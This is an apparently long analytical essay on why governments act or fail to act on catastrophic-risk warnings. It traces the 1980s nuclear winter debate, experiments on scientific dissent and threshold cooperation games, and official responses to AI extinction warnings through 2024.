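Nuclear winter is a closer precedent for extinction from AI than ozone loss or climate change is. It is the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Nobody has observed one, whereas scientists can measure ozone loss and global warming as they happen. The prediction came from computer models in the early 1980s, and scientists argued about it for the rest of the decade. The two governments best placed to act on it were also military rivals.

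### The 1983 study

*Nuclear winter*, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 1983. People often call the study TTAPS, after the authors' initials. It grew out of research on Martian dust storms, in which dust absorbs sunlight, warming the air high up and cooling the ground. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that a nuclear war would also fill the air with smoke, and the TTAPS group calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures.

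In their account, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the burning oil, plastic and wood would give off black soot. Heat from the fires would carry some of the soot high into the atmosphere, where there is little rain to wash it out. Winds would spread the soot around the Northern Hemisphere within a week or two, and it would absorb most of the sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground.

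Turco and colleagues calculated that in many scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. That is roughly 28–38°C below the Earth's average surface temperature of about 13°C. In their main scenario, the two sides exploded 10,400 weapons totaling 5,000 megatons, and the land stayed below freezing for about three months.

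The group found that a war of 100 megatons, a fiftieth of the main scenario, could be almost as bad, causing months of frost if the bombs fell on big cities. An attack of 3,000 megatons that avoided cities had milder effects. Sagan suggested that the threshold for a nuclear winter might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads. NATO and the Warsaw Pact then had about 24,000. If he was right, a country whose surprise attack prevented any retaliation would still ruin itself. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to "a small percentage" of their size.

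Other scientists doubted that there was a sharp threshold. The effects might simply get worse as more cities burned, in which case no particular number of warheads would be safe.

### How cold it would get

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. It had no oceans, which hold a great deal of heat and would keep nearby land warmer, and it spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. The TTAPS paper acknowledged that the oceans would reduce the cooling. Two- and three-dimensional models that included oceans gave temperature drops of around 10°C, according to a secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984).

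Two other early studies found severe cooling. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, did an internal study in August 1983, four months before the *Science* article. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr 2024) reports that the Livermore study broadly agreed with the TTAPS findings, which were already circulating privately. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation and found that temperatures fell by about 40°C over the United States.

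The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international council of scientific unions, then organised a much larger assessment. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* was meant to describe a middle case. It estimated that 50–150 million tonnes of smoke would remain after the first rain, including about 30 million tonnes of pure soot. That much soot over the northern mid-latitudes would block at least 90% of the sunlight.

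| Study | Estimated cooling on land |
|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | Temperatures of −15°C to −25°C |
| Livermore, 1983 | 5–10°C on average in the Northern Hemisphere, and up to 30°C in the middle of continents |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | About 40°C over the United States |
| Other two- and three-dimensional models, by late 1984 | Around 10°C |
| SCOPE, for a war between spring and early autumn | 20–40°C under dense smoke within days; average summer temperatures fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks |

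The studies' findings differ less than these numbers make it seem. For instance, SCOPE's largest figure is for land under the thickest patches of smoke, while Livermore's smallest is an average over half the world. The predicted effects also depend on the season. SCOPE expected that after a winter war, the weather in many places might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary severe winter.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, argued in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that the climate effects of a nuclear war would be milder than earlier studies had predicted. Reporters began to call this milder outcome "nuclear fall". In a CBS broadcast that December, reproduced by Retro Report, Thompson said that nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was "a real possibility".

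A milder nuclear winter could still be a catastrophe, because crops fail at temperatures that people can survive. American intelligence analysts thought the change in temperature might significantly damage harvests even if the early studies were wrong by a factor of ten. In 1988 an American interagency committee reviewed SCOPE's second volume, on farming and ecosystems, and found that if anything it understated the loss of food.

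The largest uncertainty was the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. According to *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for ‘nuclear winter’ studies* (1986), published estimates varied so widely that the effect on the climate could be either minor or massive. No experiment could settle the question, because it would have required burning a hundred cities. But hardly anyone denied that enough smoke, high enough in the atmosphere, would cool the land. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, wanted to refute the theory and criticised it in *Nature*, but conceded that he could not rule it out.

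### What the Pentagon told Congress

Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and explain what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. The Secretary of Defense's report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), did not dismiss the theory. It quoted an advisory panel that thought that, on current knowledge, both months of frost and no lasting effect were possible. This was a fair summary of the dispute. Three months earlier, a National Academy of Sciences committee had found "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, and had listed many of the same uncertainties.

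His policy conclusions did not depend on which extreme was right. He wrote that the possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and that the United States should prevent it as it already did, through deterrence, negotiated arms cuts and research on missile defence. In the preface he recalled that after each earlier scare about the global effects of nuclear weapons, officials had decided that "the most basic elements of our policy remain sound", however widespread and severe the effect might be. If officials would have kept the same policy whether or not the danger was real, scientific disagreement cannot explain why they did not change it.

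Weinberger also treated uncertainty unevenly. He wrote that it was too early to change targeting to limit fires, and the civil defence agency thought it impractical to revise its plans until the science had matured. But he suggested that missile defence might "provide an answer" to the consequences of nuclear war, although the programme was still investigating whether such a defence could work. His most striking evidence of uncertainty was a new study of fires outside cities, which found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed. Yet SCOPE's scientists considered smoke from these fires much less important than smoke from cities.

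He supported more research but did not expect reliable results soon. An interagency committee considered spending $50 million over five years, but according to Burr the agencies cut this to a few million dollars of new money, with no commitment for later years. The government gave ignorance as a reason to leave its plans alone but spent rather little to reduce it, which fits the hypothesis that disagreement is a pretext.

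The rest of Weinberger's case does not look like a pretext. Some people hoped that the fear of a nuclear winter would itself deter the Soviet Union. Weinberger replied that this would work only if Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter, and nobody in Washington could know whether they did. That objection would have stood even if every American scientist had agreed with Sagan. Weinberger also admitted that the cuts then under discussion would do little to limit the damage. The administration had proposed 5,000 ballistic-missile warheads for each side, or 10,000 in all, 5 to 20 times Sagan's suggested threshold. Getting below the threshold would have meant giving up most of the arsenal and trusting the Soviet Union to do the same.

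At a congressional hearing that month, Sagan said he would give the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had handed it in. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called Sagan's testimony a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement". The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* reports that Perle rejected Sagan's proposal for a joint American-Soviet research team because he thought Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. The two men disagreed mostly about what to do, so a better climate model would not have resolved their dispute.

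In securitization theory's terms, the Pentagon accepted that humanity might be in danger and responded with national securitization. It could do this easily because only a nuclear war can cause a nuclear winter, and American policy already aimed to prevent nuclear war. With AI, the danger would come from building the systems, which governments want to do. But an official could argue similarly that advanced AI might well escape human control, so a responsible country must build it first.

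Sagan's public role may have made the theory easier to resist. The group presented its findings at a publicised conference before the *Science* article appeared, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) described how the organisers competed for press attention. George Rathjens, an arms-control expert at MIT, thought they had published too soon. Some officials saw the theory as an attempt to push an arms-control agenda. Sagan did have such an agenda, but that isn't evidence for or against the theory's claims about soot.

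### The Soviet side

The Soviet government publicly accepted nuclear winter as fact. Its scientists presented the theory at conferences from Sicily to Helsinki, and Aleksandrov testified before Congress. He told the Soviet press that a nuclear war of any size would end the human race or reduce it to a state "lower than prehistoric". Soviet officials used the findings to argue that there was no defence against nuclear attack, that the United States was mainly to blame for the arms race and that it needed no new weapons. In domestic coverage, nobody discussed how these arguments fitted with Moscow's own opposition to deep cuts in its missiles.

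American analysts did not think the Soviet research was independent. The Soviet model was a simplified version of an American one, and a run took 40 hours on a Soviet computer, compared with about eight minutes on an American Cray. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had assumed the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, while TTAPS had assumed 100–300 million. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists admitted such errors in private but kept repeating the results in public. Two senior Soviet climate scientists, Mikhail Budyko and Kirill Kondratyev, also criticised the work.

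This evidence comes from a rival government, and some of it from a defector. A footnote in the assessment records that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and useful. Stenchikov later worked with Toon, which suggests that Toon, who co-wrote TTAPS, respected him. But Soviet scientists would have found it hard to report a different result once their government had announced the answer. American officials could therefore dismiss Soviet agreement with TTAPS as propaganda, so it carried little weight in Washington.

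The analysts admitted they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. Even so, the analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, because the evidence was not yet convincing and, "more important", the Americans were not changing their own forces. In line with the pretext hypothesis, they also predicted that if the theory ever conflicted with Soviet military doctrine, officials in Moscow would demand a standard of proof that scientists could probably never meet.

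One sign the analysts proposed watching for was a large increase in Soviet food stockpiles. This was a sensible test of whether the Soviets took nuclear winter seriously, because storing a year's food, unlike giving a speech, costs money.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Some people credit the idea of nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, and Reagan did take it seriously. In an interview on 11 February 1985, he said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could "wipe out the Earth as we know it" (Reagan Library, 1985). He recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do. He said of nuclear winter, "It's possible," and immediately went on to argue for missile defence.

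Reagan had announced the missile defence programme in March 1983, nine months before the *Science* article, so nuclear winter gave him another reason for a decision he had already made. Weinberger made a similar point about American policy in general. He wrote that it had moved in a helpful direction, although officials had adopted it "before such effects were under investigation".

The main evidence that nuclear winter research influenced Gorbachev is what he said later. In an interview in 2000, he recalled that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He had no obvious reason to invent this, and Velikhov, who became one of his advisers, could have told him about the research. But politicians often give their decisions nobler motives in hindsight, and Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and an expensive military. The American intelligence assessment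 dates from three months before he took power, so it can't show whether the research influenced him.

The timing of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is slightly more informative. Reagan's administration had first proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles of this class in 1981, so the Soviet Union had changed its position more by 1987. If nuclear winter contributed to the treaty, it probably did so by influencing Soviet leaders, and documentary evidence is scarcest on the Soviet side.

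Nuclear winter may also have influenced policy indirectly. Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that American officials changed course because they listened to critics of the arms race. Nuclear winter gave those critics a powerful argument, but they had organised huge protests before anyone had heard of it, and nobody can say how much it added to their influence.

In 1988 the United Nations accepted without dissent an expert study of the climatic effects of nuclear war. Malone, in *Nuclear Winter*, took this to mean that the political issue had been resolved, but accepting the study did not oblige any country to give up warheads. Nathan Sears counted nuclear winter among the few threats that the great powers agreed to meet with extraordinary action, but the American documents of 1984 and 1985 describe two governments that planned to continue much as before.

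### Where the science stands

The TTAPS team argued in a 1990 update that later research had confirmed the basic physics. Interest then faded until 2007, when scientists began to model a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Most of these newer studies predict effects on the global climate, but one from Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, found them negligible. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the whole literature and concludes that nuclear winter is potentially the worst consequence of nuclear war, but that the science is still "fraught with uncertainties".

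Congress ordered a new assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). In the preface, the committee's chairs wrote that fires from large nuclear explosions could alter life on Earth to an unprecedented degree "if a large quantity of smoke is produced". Scientists have far better computers than they had in 1983, but the amount of smoke is still a central question.

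Scouras and colleagues also asked why governments lost interest in nuclear winter. They gave most weight to the end of the Cold War, and some to the lack of practical remedies, the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of settling the science. The disagreement about smoke was much the same in 1992 as in 1986, but nuclear war between the superpowers had come to seem far less likely.

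## Experiments on how disagreement affects support and cooperation

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of scientific disagreement in the histories of ozone, climate change and nuclear winter, because costs, rivalries and governments were changing at the same time. In an experiment, they can vary how much scientists seem to disagree and keep everything else the same. Some experiments do this to test whether dissent reduces public support for a policy. Others use games played for real money to test whether people can cooperate against a shared danger when they don't know how bad or how close it is.

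### How much dissent it takes

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, varying how certain scientists appeared to be about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority of scientists led respondents to doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect held across social and economic backgrounds.

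Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume almost all scientists agree unless told otherwise. If so, a growing consensus would not increase support "unless skeptical voices become almost silent".

Unlike the oil industry's 1998 survey, this experiment had a comparison group, and it suggests that the industry was right to expect doubt about the science to reduce support. If people react to AI the same way, LeCun and Ng alone might keep support for regulation down, no matter how many of their colleagues changed their minds. But anyone who has heard that AI could cause extinction has probably also heard experts argue about it, so few people are likely to assume at first that AI researchers agree.

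*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* tested a level of disagreement closer to the one in AI. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed, and others read that only 63% did. A parallel test covered genetically modified food. As its title indicates, the paper reports that people's beliefs shifted with their impression of the consensus. These were beliefs about facts, and people can change such beliefs without supporting a new law.

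### One expert from each side

People usually learn about scientific dissent from a news story or a debate with one expert on each side, rather than from the percentage of experts who hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this format misleads people even when they know those percentages.

In the main experiment, 402 Americans recruited online each saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two, such as the statement that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw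 only the percentages, while others also read a sentence or two from one economist on each side.

The paired comments made people see less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the economists. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the answers about policy. Participants also rated the case for using expert opinion in policy higher when the supporting economist came first (3.25 out of 5) than when the opponent did (2.87).

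Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each of ten films, and some also read an extract from the best and the worst review. Those who read the extracts were worse at telling the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract, which forced them to read it.

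None of these experiments was about science, and few participants are likely to have had strong feelings about carbon taxes or unnamed films. But Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes similar research on climate change, in which presenting both sides led people to doubt the scientific consensus. It also reports that participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change when they read a statement stressing how widely experts agreed. Koehler's participants saw exact percentages and were still misled, so such statements probably reduce the distortion without removing it.

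The effect of a televised debate between Hinton and LeCun should depend on the question they debate. Experts are divided over the risk of extinction from AI, as the economists in Koehler's study were over the minimum wage, so a debate on that question might do little to distort people's impression of expert opinion. A debate could mislead people more about claims that most of the field accepts. For example, most respondents in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

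### Telling people that scientists agree

If dissent reduces support, correcting an exaggerated impression of it should raise support. In the "gateway belief model" of how this might happen, a message about the consensus makes people think more scientists agree. That leads them to believe in the problem and worry about it, which in turn leads them to support action.

The broadest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which had 10,527 participants. On average, they underestimated the agreement among climate scientists, measured at 97%, by about 12 percentage points. About a third of them then read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read an unrelated message. The last column of the table expresses each effect as roughly the percentage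 of the comparison group who scored below the average reader of the message, so 50% would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Share of comparison group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

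The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed, but its effect shrank at each later step and was almost zero for policy support. The 95% confidence interval for support ran from −0.03 to 0.08, so even the upper end is tiny. The remaining participants also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, which made no further difference to their worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants already knew this figure fairly accurately, or that 88% was not high enough to persuade them. The second explanation would fit Aklin and Urpelainen's finding that even a little dissent greatly reduces support.

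The participants were volunteers, 68% with university degrees and 82% from urban areas, and they read the message only once. Repeating it for years might have a larger effect. People who already supported climate policy also had little room to become more supportive.

*The "Gateway Belief" illusion* had challenged the gateway model long before this test, reanalysing the data from a well-known American experiment that claimed to show the causal chain. A statistical model can show that perceived consensus correlates with belief, and belief with support, even if people who read the message end up no more supportive than those who didn't. Comparing the two groups directly is a better test, and in the 27 countries it showed almost no difference between them.

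The Cultural Cognition Project's *They've already gotten the memo!* raises a more political objection, that survey questions about consensus mostly measure "whose side are you on". On this view, many people who deny the consensus in a survey already know what climate scientists think, so repeating the figure won't help. Politicisation also seems to weaken consensus messages among supporters of both American parties. The results of Većkalov and colleagues count against the strongest version of this objection. The message corrected right-leaning participants' impression of the consensus slightly more than other people's, probably because they had underestimated it more. But it is much easier for a voter to agree that scientists believe something than to support a carbon tax.

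Together, these experiments suggest that publicising dissent may lower support more easily than publicising agreement raises it. That would help anyone who wants a pretext for inaction. The comparison is rough because the two effects were measured with different participants and different questions.

### What the public thinks about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied how much AI experts disagree about catastrophe and then measured support for regulation. Among the nearest, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments on messages about scientists' agreement on beneficial AI. The messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by increasing perceived consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. This is the gateway model, so the earlier objection to indirect effects applies. In another,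 conducted in April 2026, Zhang presented 635 Chinese adults with AI risks described by scientists, governments, companies or other sources (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). That design can test which speakers people trust, but not how they respond when speakers contradict each other.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. So hearing an opposing view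 did not stop newcomers from becoming more worried. But the attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the public or AI researchers in general.

Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

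American polls in 2026 nevertheless found widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 43% and 73% does not measure how much opinion changed.

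Experts disagreed openly throughout those three years, yet most Americans became or remained worried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few sceptical scientists can keep the public calm. Americans may not be basing their views on expert opinion at all. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but the voters thought society-wide risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did.

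However, the polls cannot show how worried people would be if the experts agreed, and it is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment", but Americans had already been growing more negative about AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Much of the 64% may reflect those complaints.

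### Cooperating when the threshold is known

Even if every government accepted the danger, each might still leave the sacrifices to others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Climate change inspired the game, but the experimenters did not tell the players so. These were the rules:

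- Each player started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each.
- Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
- If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every player lost €15.

Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

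In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten players bought 15, each spent €6 (€1 on cheap chips and €5 on expensive ones) and received 150 × €0.05 = €7.50:

31 − 6 + 7.50 = €32.50

If nobody bought any, each player ended with 31 − 15 = €16. A selfish player might hope to buy nothing while the other nine bought 15 each. But the group would then have only 135 chips and miss the threshold, leaving the selfish player with:

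31 + (135 × 0.05) − 15 = €22.75

A player who cheated therefore lost €9.75. Each player had a good reason to contribute if they expected the others to do so, which turned the problem into one of coordination. Barrett describes this logic in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*: "nature herself enforces an agreement". Coordination could still fail. A player who expected nobody else to buy chips had no reason to buy any, since 20 chips would not reach the threshold.

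In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but this uncertainty changed very little. Buying nothing instead of 15 chips saved a player €6 and forfeited €0.75 in payments, a net gain of €5.25. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than that gain, so cheating was a mistake.

### Why cooperation collapsed

In a third version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after the players had bought their chips. The group could make itself safe by buying all 200. Each player would then have 31 − 11 + 10 = €30, nearly twice the €16 they would have if nobody bought anything.

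But one more chip now reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. Its buyer could expect to gain 1% of €15, or €0.15, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore cost its buyer €1 and returned €0.20, although the ten players together gained €2 from it. If nine players bought 20 chips each and the tenth bought only the ten cheap ones, the tenth could expect €38 instead of €30. If everyone bought only the cheap chips, the group would have 100 chips and be certain to suffer the loss, leaving each player with €20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

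| What players did not know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one player bought far fewer than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, and then 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, they said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

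The players in those groups knew about the danger because the rules explained it, yet they set ambitious targets and then broke their promises. An observer might have concluded that they did not believe in the danger. Governments that sign declarations about AI and then do little may be in the same position. Their inaction is not by itself evidence of honest doubt or a pretext.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how precisely players needed to know the threshold. Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05 payment. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, it also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying the chip makes sense for that player when:

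15 / R ≥ 0.95, so R ≤ 15.8

The theory therefore predicted cooperation when the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and failure when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
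| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four fifths of the uncertainty, but still no group avoided catastrophe. Better science would have helped only if it had narrowed the range to below the dividing line. Each row represents only ten groups. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups and not a replication.

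### What the games suggest about AI

For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people could no longer control a system, and nobody knows where that level is. Experts also disagree about how bad the result would be. If AI worked like the game, uncertainty about the threshold would be the main obstacle to cooperation, and expert agreement on whether the outcome would be extinction or a smaller disaster would not help much.

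That conclusion depends on the amounts in the game. The smallest possible loss was €10, and nobody doubted that the group would lose at least that much if it missed the threshold. LeCun comes closer to denying that there would be any loss. When the threshold was known, players had a reason to cooperate only if the expected loss was at least €5.25. They would have had no such reason if they had thought the chance that the €15 loss was real was below 35%. The experiments therefore do not show that it is harmless to disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible.

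A larger potential loss also gives players a reason to cooperate under greater uncertainty about the threshold. By the formula above, players facing a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 would have had a reason to cooperate if the loss had been at least €95. Extinction is worse than any loss an experimenter can impose, so governments that believed it was at stake might cooperate without knowing where the threshold was. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the compatible argument that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is growing, which leaves more room for cooperation. Disagreement about severity could then matter a good deal, because it would affect whether governments thought the loss was big enough to justify cooperating.

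All the players also knew the range and saw the same wheel, whereas governments can choose between experts who give them different ranges or say there is no threshold. In related games, players cooperated least when they did not know the odds of each possible threshold, which is closer to the situation with AI. Groups coped better if members shared the burden fairly and signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

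Another difference is that the players' chips were added together, so one player could make up another's shortfall, as one country can cut more emissions when another cuts less. A single AI developer might cross the threshold alone, and no amount of restraint by others would compensate. That makes a defector more dangerous than in the game.

Warnings about an uncertain threshold can still help. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none, though still not enough to be safe. They recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive than free-riding. An AI agreement could try restricting those countries' access to advanced chips, for example, and it would not have to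 wait for scientists to find the threshold.

### From volunteers to governments

Dissent could affect officials either less or more than it affects the people in these experiments. Someone earning 25 cents for a five-minute survey has little reason to question a misleading pair of comments, while a minister has advisers, can read a full scientific assessment and may return to the subject for years. But a minister also has to defend a decision against opponents, who will quote any dissenting scientist they can find. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports what officials thought in 2022 and 2023, but such a survey cannot show how they would respond if the experts came to agree.

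Governments are also not single decision-makers. The Reagan administration's decision on CFCs came out of a fight between departments that had read the same science. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, ten anonymous students with equal stakes made one decision and had no further dealings with each other. The United States and China are unequal, know each other's record, can punish each other and care about which of them comes out ahead. The students could lose €15, but they did not have to fear that a rival would use the money to dominate them. If rivalry explains governments' behaviour, the game leaves out the most important motive.

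The most serious difficulty in applying these experiments to governments is that experimenters decide at random who hears about dissent, whereas officials choose which experts to invite. Random assignment lets the experiments show cause and effect, but it also prevents them from detecting cases where an official who already opposes regulation invites sceptics for that reason. A closer test would give randomly chosen officials briefings that differed only in how they described the experts' disagreement, then track how those officials voted or spent money.

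## What governments said and did about AI extinction warnings

Experiments cannot show why a particular official ignored a warning. The public record from 2023 to 2026 shows at least what officials said about extinction from AI and what they did next. Those who did less than the warners wanted gave five kinds of reason:

- Experts disagree about whether the danger is real.
- Evidence is lacking, whatever the experts believe.
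- A rival would win if one country held back.
- The people giving the warning are self-interested.
- Other harms from AI are more urgent.

Among the reasons for discounting extinction warnings, only expert disagreement and missing evidence concern the science. An official who worries mainly about a rival, or about fraud and job losses, could accept everything Hinton says about extinction and still put those concerns first. Officials who distrust the motives of the people giving the warnings could keep ignoring them even if every expert agreed.

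The reasons governments give may not be their real ones. Historians have the Reagan administration's memos about CFCs, but nobody has published comparable memos about AI. Some of the remarks below also come from politicians answering reporters before an election.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the *Statement on AI Risk* and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test companies' models, saying that developers should not be "marking their own homework", and held the Bletchley summit a week later. He also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

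Sunak therefore treated the same uncertainty as a reason to fund testing and a reason not to legislate. These positions are consistent if testing costs little and a bad law does a lot of harm. However, he also said he was reluctant to regulate as a point of principle because he believed in innovation, so he might have avoided legislation even if the experts had agreed.

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". LeCun had called the extinction threat preposterous five months earlier. Such dissent evidently did not stop governments from describing the danger in strong terms, though the declaration committed them only to more talks and research.

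In February 2024 a House of Lords committee told the government that its view of AI safety had become too narrow and that it should pay more attention to economic opportunities and to nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for probabilities of 80–90%. On that scale, the committee was leaving a 10–20% chance of an existential danger within a decade, which is about Hinton's estimate, though the peers probably meant to convey a lower risk.

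California came closest to passing a strict law when its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it.

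Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. They wrote that it lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" and would hurt the state's innovation economy. Zoe Lofgren, who led the group, had complained earlier the same month that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven ones such as discrimination. Because the letters combined objections about evidence, other harms and economic cost, they do not show which would have been enough on its own.

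Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also thought it could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Someone who feared extinction could share that objection, since it is about the bill and not the risk. Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, so he did not always wait for certainty before regulating AI.

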